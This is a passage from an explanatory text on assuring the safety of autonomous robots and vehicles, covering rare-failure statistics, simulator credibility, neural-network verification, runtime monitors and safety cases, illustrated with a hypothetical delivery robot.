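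A single run may not show how the robot will perform even in that scenario, because sensor noise and learned software can make the outcome vary. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that after 20 successes in 20 trials, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is only 83.2%, so the robot could still fail about one time in six. More successful repeats would raise the bound, but they don't add variety. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that claims about unfamiliar objects depend on the number of objects tested, not the number of trials.

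A pass also applies only to the configuration tested. According to *Physical AI*, even changing how often the controller updates, or how many past observations it uses, alters the system under test. In simulation, a company can rerun the whole scenario catalogue overnight for a new version, which it could hardly do on a track.

The share of test scenarios a system passes is not a safety rate, because engineers fill scenario catalogues with difficult cases. To estimate a safety rate, they also need to know how often each scenario occurs, as in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs.

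### The arithmetic of rare failures

The simplest method is to draw simulated scenarios at random, as often as they occur in reality, and count the failures. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, give the variance of such an average as the variance of a single outcome divided by the number of runs, *n*. If each run ends in a collision with probability *p*, the typical error as a fraction of *p* is

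*√[(1 − p) / (pn)] ≈ 1/√(pn)*

To estimate a robot's collision rate in simulation with a typical error of 10%, engineers need to see about 100 collisions. If the robot collides once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs. To be 95% confident of an error below 10%, they need about 384 million. At ten seconds a run, 100 million runs take about 32 years on one computer or 12 days on a thousand.

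Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator and correcting for it afterwards. If *f(x)* is the probability of scenario *x* on the street and *g(x)* is its probability in the test, the estimate is

*failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over all runs that ended in a failure*

Suppose a child runs out in one crossing in 10,000, and the Model D fails to stop for one such child in 100. It then has one collision per million crossings on average. The engineers can make a child run out in every simulated crossing and count each collision as 1/10,000 of a collision. They then need about 10,000 runs, instead of 100 million, to see 100 collisions.

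Real problems have many more parameters, and finding a good *g* is hard. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated traffic to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments that mattered most. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The faster estimate is only as accurate as *f*. If children actually run out in one crossing in 1,000, the calculated rate is ten times too low, however many runs the engineers add. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) say that guarantees from simulation alone can be biased because real conditions are hard to model.

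The test must also include every kind of scenario in which the robot can fail. If every run includes a child, the engineers learn nothing about collisions that happen without one. They can guard against this by keeping half of the runs ordinary, but those runs reveal other rare failures as slowly as before.

Adaptive stress testing has a different aim, which is to find the most probable way for the system to fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. At each moment of a simulation, a learning algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a change in the child's speed. It searches for a sequence of disturbances *x₁, x₂, … x<sub>T</sub>* that ends in a failure and has the largest value of

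*log f(x₁) + log f(x₂) + … + log f(x<sub>T</sub>)*

For example, the Model D might hit the child if the child sprints unusually fast, which has a probability of one in ten million, or if the camera, which misses the child in 1% of frames, does so three frames in a row. If the misses are independent, three in a row have a probability of one in a million, so the algorithm should select the camera failure, and the engineers know to work on the camera first. But finding this one route to failure doesn't give the overall failure rate, because thousands of less probable routes could together contribute more to that rate.

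### Whether the simulator is credible

These calculations describe the simulated robot, so regulators ask manufacturers for evidence about the toolchain, the models and software that produce the results. Under the 2022 EU regulation, manufacturers must address what the toolchain can simulate, how closely it reproduces measured data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's operational design domain.

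The UN rules of June 2026, which include UN Regulation No. 185 for countries that use type approval, require more than simulation. *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum, requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world tests. Manufacturers must show that each type of test is credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. It is sensible to include track tests in this requirement because they are also models, and a foam dummy on a rail, for example, may look and move very little like a child.

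An assessor can also use simulation to confirm the manufacturer's results. Under the European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), such tests should stay within the scope and capability of the simulation toolchain.

To check a simulator, engineers run the same concrete scenarios on the track and in simulation and compare the measurements. They can also reconstruct events from road logs and check whether the simulated vehicle reacts as the real one did. They should compare intermediate steps as well as outcomes, because errors can cancel out. If the simulated Model D detects the child 0.2 s too late but brakes too sharply, it may stop in the right place. Engineers who compared only the outcome would then trust the simulator in other scenarios, where the two errors no longer cancel.

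A good match also applies only to the conditions that the engineers compared. If thirty simulated stops match real ones on dry paving, that is little evidence that the simulation is accurate on wet leaves, and no evidence that its camera images are realistic. Somebody also has to decide how close the match must be. The UN rules rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in the meeting records published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. UN delegates are still discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle rules. They have yet to settle questions including credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

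### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Instead of arguing that a simulator is accurate, testers can measure its error and correct for it. They run a large number of simulations, repeat a few of the same scenarios with the real robot, and calculate

*estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials*

If the robot succeeds in 80% of simulations, but its success rate in the paired trials is 6 percentage points lower in reality than in simulation, the estimated real success rate is 74%. The correction removes the simulator's average error, whatever its cause. A confidence interval around the estimate must account for chance variation in both the simulation average and the average paired difference. The paired difference usually adds more uncertainty because there are so few paired trials.

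Badithela and colleagues tested this method, which they call SureSim, on a robot arm that had learned from 200 demonstrations to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate. To see how well it would handle other objects, they collected about 120, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each from a photograph. The arm tried each object from five starting positions and received a score between 0 and 1. With 60 paired objects alone, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.187 wide. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 0.16. They calculated that getting an interval that narrow without simulation would have taken over 25% more real trials.

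The gain depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. If simulated and real scores vary equally and have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the gap between them is 2(1 − *ρ*) times the variance of the real scores. Simulation therefore helps only if the correlation is above 0.5. In the tomato experiment, the correlation was 0.72. In another experiment, which used a general-purpose robot model called π₀, it was 0.59, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by about 20%. When the researchers dropped one of the four starting positions from that experiment, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer reduced the number of real trials. The robot and the simulator were the same in both cases, so a simulator that helps answer one question may not help with a very similar one.

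The method works well for average scores but cannot establish that a failure is very rare. If 60 paired trials of the Model D all end without a collision, both in the simulator and on the pavement, the measured gap is zero. By the zero-failure bound, however, the real robot could still collide in up to 5% of such trials, and a million more simulations would not lower that figure.

Pairing is also impractical when nobody can reproduce the real scene in a simulator. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) avoids pairing by treating each real trial as a bet. To test whether the collision rate could be 10%, the testers imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that each trial will end without a collision. If the rate is 10%, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the gambler reaches 20, the testers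 reject 10%. They repeat this for every other rate, and the rates they cannot reject form the confidence interval.

The simulators only determine how much to bet. With a large stake, the gambler gains 10% after each trial without a collision and loses 90% after a collision, so 32 trials in a row without a collision are enough to reject the 10% collision rate. With half that stake, it takes 62. The large stake makes sense if the simulators correctly predict few collisions. If their predictions are wrong, the gambler loses money and the interval stays wide, but it remains valid because only real outcomes count as evidence. In Chen and Weng's experiments, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those from existing methods, and 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer.

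Luo and colleagues also work without pairs. They train a neural network on simulations, older software versions and other robots to predict real results, then correct its predictions using real trials not used in training. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4%, so the same precision would take up to about 38% fewer real trials. Chen and Weng object that the method's guarantee holds only for large samples, which is a serious limitation when real trials are scarce.

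### AI agents that generate edge cases

Language models can now write scenarios, run them and use the results to write harder ones. Hodge and colleagues built such a system on a laptop. One model proposes layouts, another criticises them, and a simulator runs each layout 50 times. The first model then proposes similar layouts if the robot did badly and different ones otherwise.

The robot under test had to visit numbered tiles in a circular room without hitting obstacles. It had already trained on 15 million randomly generated layouts. The researchers compared 512 layouts from the AI agents with 512 from each of two random generators. The agents' layouts caused more collisions and more failed runs. In one version of a layout, with obstacles clustered densely near the start, the robot had 144 collisions in 50 runs. The researchers also traced failures to blocked tiles that forced the robot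 to reverse blind, since its laser sensor faced forwards.

However, the agents explored less of the room than the random generators did. They tended to place obstacles along the eight main compass directions, and usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and twenty tiles. Some layouts exceeded the limit of ten obstacles set in the instructions. A failure in such a layout is outside the stated conditions and may not count against the robot. Hodge and colleagues recommend random layouts for breadth and the agents for difficult cases, which seems right.

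Ghazal and colleagues used two language models to cause crashes in CARLA, a driving simulator. A cheaper model writes the movements of the surrounding cars, and a stronger one gives it new directions when the search stops making progress. On average, 90.79% of their scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79.09% for an evolutionary search and 64.03% for a method that uses a single language model without feedback. But the evolutionary search found more collisions per simulated hour, 179 compared with 136 for the two-model method.

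A hit rate of 91% does not mean that the car is dangerous, because the researchers used models to pick difficult scenarios and did not weight them by how often they occur. The rate also includes collisions that the car could not have avoided. A collision counted as avoidable if, in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 m of free space to one side or enough distance ahead to stop. By this rough test, about 60% were avoidable. The other 40% probably reveal little about the software, since a perfect driver might have crashed too.

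Developers can also train on the scenarios they find. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, a language model drafts a formal description of each scenario, and separate software checks both the description and the resulting simulation. All but one of the 204 accepted scenarios were valid, and training on them made a learned driving program fail less often in critical scenarios. If developers train on such scenarios, a certification body should ask for results on scenarios they did not use for training.

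### Failures outside the simulator

A search can find only failures that the simulator can represent. Hodge and colleagues' room contained tiles and stationary obstacles, so no search could have produced a child running out. Similarly, if a simulator draws every shopfront as a matt wall, the Model D will pass every one in a hundred million runs. An importance-sampling estimate would then be very precise but omit collisions with mirrored glass.

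The objection is strongest when a search that finds no failures is used as evidence of safety. It matters less when the search finds a failure, because engineers can repeat the scenario on a track and see whether the real robot fails too. Many planning faults can also be found without much realism. Hodge and colleagues cite earlier work in which a crude simulation exposed bugs in a robot's navigation. A robot that gets stuck among boxes will probably do so whether or not the boxes look real.

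Engineers can also look outside the simulator for conditions it omits. A language model may suggest mirrored shopfronts as a functional scenario even if the simulator cannot draw them, and a tester can then put a mirror on the test track. Paired trials can reveal a missing condition that nobody has suggested, because the real robot would crash where the simulated one did not, but only if the trials include that condition. If one street in 200 has a mirrored shopfront, 60 trials on randomly chosen streets have a 74% chance of missing all of them.

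## Mathematical proofs and runtime monitors

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. If engineers prove that a robot stops before every obstacle up to 60 m away, the proof covers an obstacle at 23.7 m even if nobody tested that distance. But a street with a mirrored shopfront may violate the assumptions, and the proof would then not apply.

Mathematicians call some proofs of this kind certificates, meaning that anyone can use them to check a result without repeating the work of finding it. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime, because anyone can multiply them. Such a certificate needs no accredited body and never expires, whereas a safety certificate concerns a real machine on a given date. A proof can supply part of the evidence for a safety certificate, but a certification body still has to judge whether the equations in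 the proof describe the robot.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves that a system can never reach an unsafe state. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced the method in 2004. Engineers first write down the system's state *x*, such as a robot's position and speed, and equations for how the state changes. They then look for a function *B(x)* that meets three conditions:

1. *B(x)* is zero or less in every state where the system may start.
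2. *B(x)* is greater than zero in every unsafe state.
3. *B(x)* never increases while the system runs.

If a system starts at or below zero and can never rise, it will never reach the unsafe states, which all lie above zero. The proof covers infinitely many paths without requiring simulation.

Suppose a wheeled robot drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². It stops in 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 m. If *v* is its speed and *d* its distance from the wall, a suitable function is

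*B = v²/(2 × 6) − d*

*B* is the distance the robot needs to stop minus the distance it has left. If it starts braking 9 m from the wall, *B* is 8.3 − 9 = −0.7, so the starting condition holds. In an unsafe state the robot has reached the wall and is still moving, so *d* is zero and *B* is positive. While the robot brakes, the distance it needs and the distance it has left shrink at the same rate, so *B* stays constant. All three conditions hold, so the robot cannot hit the wall.

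On a slippery floor the robot may brake at only 3 m/s². It then needs 16.7 m to stop, and if it starts braking 9 m from the wall, it hits it at about 6.8 m/s. The proof is still correct for robots that brake at 6 m/s², but this robot no longer does. The stopping distance calculated for 6 m/s² shrinks only half as fast as the distance left to the wall, so *B* rises and the third condition fails.

Engineers can redo the proof with 3 m/s² to cover every floor that allows at least that much braking, provided the robot starts to brake 16.7 m from the wall. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², the robot would need 50 m. The proof is useful here because it replaces the vague question of whether the robot is safe on wet floors with one that a laboratory can answer by measurement. It does not show how often a floor will be more slippery than the assumed limit. It also leaves out anything the engineers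 did not put in the equations. For example, a delay of 0.1 s before braking adds 1 m to the stopping distance, enough to make the robot hit the wall on the dry floor as well.

For a robot with many joints or a learned controller, *B* is hard to find by hand. Researchers can train a neural network to serve as *B*, but they must then prove that the network meets the conditions in every state.

### Proofs about neural networks

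A verification tool for neural networks takes a network, a range of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It either proves the property for every input in the range, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. Most tools calculate upper and lower bounds for the output and split the range when the bounds are too loose.

For example, suppose a network computes 2*x* − *y*, where *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 1, and the output should stay below 1.5. The output lies between −1 and 2, which neither proves nor disproves the property, so the tool splits the range at *x* = 0.5. In the lower half, the output is at most 1, which proves the property there. In the upper half, the tool finds that *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 give an output of 2, which violates the property. Real networks make thousands of such calculations, and the number of splits can grow very quickly.

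The best-known test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each, which take five numbers about the two aircraft and recommend a turn. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, recall that the first attempts to prove properties of these networks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found a violation in the other 47.

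| Networks | Parameters | Property | Best results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct turn advice over ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 186 of 186 cases settled |
| Neural safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system stays within its safety limits, from every state in a bounded range | 12 of 12 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to one or more pixels do not change the label | 18 of 18 |
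| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements do not change the label | 99 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 does not change the label | 123 of 200 by the overall winner, 200 by another tool |

Neural safety certificates are closely related to barrier certificates. So far, they exist for control problems with two to six state variables. Half of the twelve certificates violated the required properties.

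The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tools settled every case for a network with 138 million parameters, but the overall winner failed on many cases for transformers with about 70,000. The kind of arithmetic in the network and the size of the input range also matter. The range can be very small. For the indoor classifiers, the proofs cover camera movements of distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a delivery robot's camera will shake far more than that at every joint in the paving. Such a proof may reveal that a network is fragile, but it has little bearing on whether the robot will recognise a child in the rain.

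The tools also make mistakes. In the competition's main track, the winner gave one incorrect answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, gave none. The tool that settled all 200 transformer cases gave ten incorrect answers on other networks. Its perfect score on the transformer cases is hard to confirm because the organisers of that test had filtered out most of the images with known violations, so a faulty tool that always answered "holds" could have gone unnoticed. A certification body should therefore prefer a tool that outputs a proof for a separate program to check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

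None of these tools can handle the large models that now control many experimental robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs movements. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes such models as far beyond what existing verification tools can handle. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls scaling to large policy models a bottleneck. According to *LEAP* (2026), developers of current models judge an action only by running it on the robot, so they discover that an action is invalid only after it fails.

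Faster tools would solve only part of this problem, because a proof also needs a precise definition of the inputs it covers. An engineer can easily define "every image within 1/255 of this one", but nobody has a formula for "every image that contains a child".

### A camera in the loop

When a robot steers by camera, engineers want to prove properties of the whole loop, in which the camera image affects the command, the command moves the robot, and the movement changes the next image. The proof therefore needs a description of what the camera will capture from every position.

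In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) worked on such a proof for automatic emergency braking. A simulated car approaches a stationary obstacle. Twenty times a second, one network uses a 32 × 32 pixel image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and another sets how hard the car brakes. No simple equations describe a camera, so the researchers replaced it with a generative network that generates an image for each distance. In their own version of this network, a few physical conditions, such as the lighting, account for all the variation between images at the same distance.

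They divided starting distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. With greyscale images from an existing generative network, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. With colour images from their own network, they had settled more than 80% of the cells after 550 hours.

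Most of the failures probably come from the car's physical limits rather than faults in the software. The modelled car can brake at no more than 7.9 m/s², which by the stopping formula is too little to avoid the obstacle from about 32% of the starting states. The proof is a strong result about the modelled car because it shows that the software brakes successfully in nearly every case where braking can succeed.

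A more accurate perception network was much harder to verify. In about ten hours of computing on the colour version, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with a small conventional network, but only 10 with a larger network that used attention, the mechanism behind transformers. The larger network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate, so a manufacturer that wants a proof may have to choose a less accurate network.

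The result also applies only to images that the generative network can generate. Akinwande and colleagues trained that network on simulated images, and they acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee that its images match those from a real camera.

Other researchers assume a limit on the perception error instead of modelling the images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calls this assumption a perception contract. Suppose the robot that needs 8.3 m to stop measures its distance from the wall by camera, with an error of at most 0.5 m. If it brakes when the measured distance falls to 8.8 m, the true distance is at least 8.3 m, and the barrier certificate applies again.

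According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers have used such contracts to prove that a car stays in its lane. They checked the contracts themselves only against recorded data, because the way a real perception system depends on its surroundings is too complex for a proof.

The contract is then a statistical claim, however rigorous the rest of the proof is. If engineers check 3,000 randomly chosen images and the error never exceeds 0.5 m, the zero-failure bound still allows a larger error in one image out of 1,000. At 20 images a second, that is one such error every 50 seconds. A single error may do no harm, because the next image corrects it, but a mirrored shopfront can cause errors for as long as the robot faces it.

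Proofs are becoming easier to produce. *LEAP* notes that language models combined with the proof checker Lean now write proofs that a computer can check. This helps in proving that the conclusion follows from the contract, but a proof checker cannot confirm what a camera will record in the street.

### Proving the monitor instead

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the learned controller unproved and surrounding it with parts that are simple enough to prove. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A runtime monitor checks whether the machine is still in a state from which a simple fallback controller could keep it safe. A switch hands control to the fallback just before the machine would leave those states.

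In the braking example, the monitor calculates *B* continuously and applies the brakes before *B* rises above zero. The proof requires that the brakes work as assumed, that the monitor measures distance and speed correctly, and that it reacts in time. The learned controller does not appear in the proof. Even if it issued random commands, the robot wouldn't hit the wall. The manufacturer could replace it without changing the proof, as long as the new controller cannot interfere with the monitor, the switch or the fallback.

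Aviation has a standard for this approach, ASTM F3269, under the name run-time assurance. ASTM International published it for drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. Developers build the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level of assurance required for the hazard, and can accept a lower level for the complex function. An aircraft cannot simply stop, so its recovery function might make it climb, turn back or land.

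Corsi and colleagues apply a similar idea to large robot models. The large model passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network with two layers of 32 neurons. This network also receives readings from simple sensors, such as a laser scanner, and selects the action. The researchers look for sensor readings at which the small network never chooses a forbidden action, whatever numbers the large model sends, so a hallucination cannot cause one at those readings. For the remaining readings, a runtime shield checks each action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

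In a simulated indoor task with a vision-language-action model, the verification tool certified 91.2% of the possible inputs in 45 minutes. Without the shield, the robot broke the safety rules in 2.7% of runs. With the shield, it never broke them, but it completed its task in 68.2% of runs, down from 80.1%. In tests of a version of the method on a real wheeled robot, the robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and collided in 27.8% of runs without it.

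This is promising, though 18 clean runs are compatible with a collision rate of up to 15%. The researchers also set the tool to accept that up to 0.5% of the certified inputs might be unsafe, so the certified part is not an absolute proof. They also assume that the sensors are properly calibrated. The simulated scanner has only 11 beams over 180°, which leaves gaps of about 30 cm between beams at a distance of 1 m. It cannot detect a table leg in one of these gaps, so the robot could satisfy the rule "do not drive forward if a beam reports an obstacle" and still hit the leg.

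Corsi and colleagues also point out that the method covers only rules about what the simple sensors measure. A rule against placing a glass near the edge of a table would require recognising both objects, and so would again depend on the large model.

### Detecting, switching and stopping

A monitor can check the robot's motion, as in the braking example, or whether the robot is still within its operational design domain, or whether the robot's own parts are working. For example, if a sensor that normally reports 20 times a second drops to 10, something has probably failed, even if each report looks plausible.

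*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes monitors for a robot arm designed to catch debris in space. Engineers wrote 20 requirements in a precise form, covering, for example, where the gripper may touch an object and with how much force. They then deliberately introduced faults, which the monitors detected. Tests on physical hardware also revealed limitations in requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation. Such monitors work well for faults that somebody has described.

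The monitor also has to act early enough. If it checks the robot's state every 0.1 s and the switch takes another 0.2 s, a robot at 10 m/s travels up to 3 m before the brakes engage, so it needs 11.3 m to stop instead of 8.3 m. If the learned controller accelerates at 2 m/s² in the meantime, the stopping distance grows to about 12.5 m. Since nobody has proved anything about that controller, the designer has to assume the worst command it can give.

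A designer might respond by making the monitor very cautious, but this causes more false alarms. A monitor that makes ten checks a second and gives one false alarm in 100,000 checks will stop the robot about every 2.8 hours. An operator with a thousand robots would face about 360 unnecessary stops an hour and would be tempted to loosen the limits.

After the switch, the fallback should bring the robot into a mitigated risk condition. This is usually a stop, but stopping can be dangerous. A walking robot may fall if it loses power, and a delivery robot that halts in the middle of a crossing blocks traffic. Waymo's cars caused trouble during the power cut in San Francisco because so many of them had stopped.

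*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where no fallback may be available. An automated car reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain, and a remote operator takes over to steer it through. Halfway through, the radio link fails. The operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system was not designed to drive there. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. Several of the same researchers had earlier concluded from simulations that braking in a straight line on an urban road could be unsafe when another vehicle was following.

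One proposal is that a vehicle should drive only where it can still reach a suitable stopping place on its own if the remote connection fails. A separate system could be dedicated to that manoeuvre. This is a better criterion than network coverage, because nobody can guarantee a radio link, but it makes the fallback harder to prove safe. A system that only brakes needs no camera, whereas one that steers past workers to a safe place has to perceive them, which gives it performance limitations of its own. The Simplex architecture works best where a very simple action is nearly always safe, as it is for a robot arm but much less so for a car in traffic.

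### Shared blind spots

A monitor protects people only if it detects when the controller goes wrong. Suppose a controller gives one unsafe command per 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of unsafe commands. If the two fail independently, one unsafe command gets through per 100,000 hours.

Now suppose that 10% of the unsafe commands come from situations where the monitor has the same blind spot, such as mirrored shopfronts. The monitor misses all of these and 1% of the others, so it misses

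*0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109*

or 10.9% of all unsafe commands. One then gets through about every 9,200 hours, nearly eleven times as often as the independent calculation suggests. The table shows the average time between unsafe commands that get through.

| Unsafe commands in a shared blind spot | Monitor misses 1% of the rest | Monitor misses 0.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 hours | 1,000,000 hours |
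| 1% | 50,000 hours | 91,000 hours |
| 10% | 9,200 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 50% | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

If a monitor and controller share a blind spot of 10%, making the monitor ten times better at everything else improves the result by only 8%, while reducing the blind spot to 1% improves it more than fivefold. Developers should therefore work on making the monitor different from the controller before making it more accurate.

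Separate software is not enough to ensure that two systems fail independently. Two networks trained on the same images can fail together, as can two versions of a program written by different teams. Different types of sensors can also share a weakness. For example, a mirror can cause false readings in both a camera and a laser scanner. An ultrasonic sensor would detect the mirror because sound bounces off glass, but designers must first anticipate that glass will be a hazard.

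The size of the shared blind spot is also hard to measure. If unsafe commands occur once every 1,000 hours, a developer needs about 100,000 hours of operation to observe 100. If the monitor misses 11 of them, its true miss rate could still be anywhere from 6% to 19%, so an unsafe command might get through as often as every 5,300 hours or as rarely as every 18,000. A simulator would produce cases faster, but only of the kinds it can represent.

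A certification body that receives a claim of one failure in 100,000 hours should ask how the applicant justified multiplying the two rates. Without evidence of independence, the monitor's miss rate alone is a poor basis for the claim.

### Certificates that the robot evaluates during operation

A robot can carry the conditions of use from its safety certificate in a form that its software checks while it works. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, call this self-certification, extending the usual term for a manufacturer's own declaration. They expect the robot to check whether it is still within the bounds under which it was certified, but not to recertify itself once it has left them.

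The design gives the robot four models. The safety model contains the limits and assumptions from the original certification. The self model describes the robot's parts and how each should behave, while the task model lists what the robot has to do. The interaction model sets out what the robot must communicate to people. A central decision-making program compares these models with what is happening.

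For example, a drone may have to report its status to the ground at least once a second. If its antenna is damaged, the self model records that the antenna no longer works. A runtime monitor then detects that the drone can't meet the reporting requirement and alerts the decision-making program, which checks whether the antenna has lost only its ability to receive. If so, the drone can continue to report. If the drone has no way to compensate, it may have to make an emergency landing. Engineers can test this logic by having a computer check every combination of failures in the model.

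The weak point is translating the certification documents into monitors. Fisher and colleagues planned to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting them automatically from long, informal documents would be extremely complex. If the documents assume dry paving without stating it, the monitor will not check for water.

Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, developed conditional safety certificates for machines that have to work together although different companies built them, such as a tractor and the equipment it pulls. The developer prepares several guarantees in advance, and each depends on conditions that the machines can check when they connect. Some conditions concern the machine's surroundings, and others are guarantees that it needs from its partner. For the Model D delivery robot at a crossing with a networked traffic signal,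 the certificate might look like this:

| Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The robot can safely cross alone | The signal guarantees its reports at performance level d; the data link responds within 0.3 s; the water sensor reads dry |
| The robot can safely cross with a remote operator's approval | The data link responds within 0.3 s; the water sensor reads dry |
| The robot can safely wait at the kerb | None |

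The robot uses the highest row in the table whose conditions all hold. If a city installs a signal that guarantees only level c, the robot asks a remote operator instead of crossing alone. An assessor examines every row before the robot goes into service, so the robot selects only from guarantees that a person has approved. Machines that nobody tested together can therefore work together, as long as their guarantees fit. The table does not help with a new kind of hazard, because every condition in it was set at the design stage.

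Yes-or-no conditions are easy to check but crude, since light rain and a cloudburst may both count as "wet". Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, calculate a degree of confidence instead. Their example is a self-parking car that must detect pedestrians. They use a probabilistic network to link conditions such as fog, rain, light and speed to the detector's reliability, and update the network with measurements as the car drives. The car could then slow down as confidence falls, before confidence reaches a fixed limit.

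Their work also shows why a person should review limits that software has learned. The researchers had an algorithm derive some of the limits from simulation runs. For one combination of lighting and sun angle, the resulting rules allow speeds up to 44 km/h, forbid speeds between 44 and 57 km/h, and allow speeds above 57 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. An engineer would be unlikely to accept that speeding up makes a car safer, and the pattern probably reflects the particular simulations the algorithm learned from.

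All of these methods rely on the robot's own perception of its surroundings. In the talk abstract *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments*, Rasmus Adler of Fraunhofer IESE writes that it is still unclear how to certify that a system will always understand its situation well enough to manage all risks. If wet leaves cover the Model D's water sensor so that it reads dry, every condition in the top row of the robot's certificate can appear to hold while it drives into the flood.

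## How a safety case turns evidence into a claim

By this stage, the maker of the Model D delivery robot might have a certified emergency stop, a few thousand miles of test records, simulation results and a proof about braking. None of these alone shows that the robot is safe on a pavement, so the maker still needs an argument that connects them to that conclusion. Engineers call this argument, together with its evidence, a safety case. The wider term "assurance case" also covers arguments about other properties, such as security.

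Britain introduced safety cases after a government committee examined workplace safety in the 1970s. The committee found that detailed rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking and were often out of date soon after they took effect, as Graydon and Holloway (2016) recount in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The method later spread to offshore oil, railways, defence and cars.

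Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain why safety cases suit autonomous machines. An auditor can check every document that a conventional standard requires, but the standard does not explain why those documents show that the machine is safe. Its committee may have assumed, for example, that safety functions are simple. That assumption fails if a robot relies on a neural network to recognise people, yet an auditor could work through the whole standard without noticing. A safety case requires the maker to write down why the evidence shows that the machine is safe.

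### A small case for the delivery robot

A safety case breaks a top claim down into smaller claims until each one can be supported by evidence, such as a test report. Context defines the terms of a claim. An assumption is a statement that the case relies on but does not support.

Many industries draw these parts as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which calls claims "goals" and evidence "solutions". A "strategy" explains how the authors divided a goal into smaller ones. As an indented list, a much simplified case for the Model D might look like this:

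- **Goal:** The Model D, with software version 4.2, is acceptably safe on dry pavements in two named districts
  - **Context:** The robot's operational design domain, and the level of risk that the city has accepted
  - **Strategy:** Show that the robot controls each hazard on the hazard list
    - **Assumption (the environment enters here):** The list includes every serious hazard on these pavements
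    - **Goal:** The robot stops before it hits a person
      - **Goal:** It detects at least 99.9% of people by the time they are 2 m away
        - **Solution:** Report on 3,000 randomly chosen encounters, with no misses
        - **Assumption:** Future encounters will resemble those in the report
      - **Goal:** It stops within 1 m of detecting a person
        - **Solution:** Report on 60 braking tests
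        - **Assumption:** The paving allows braking at 2 m/s² or more
    - **Goal:** The robot does not tip over onto anyone
      - **Solution:** Report on tilt tests with a 20 kg load

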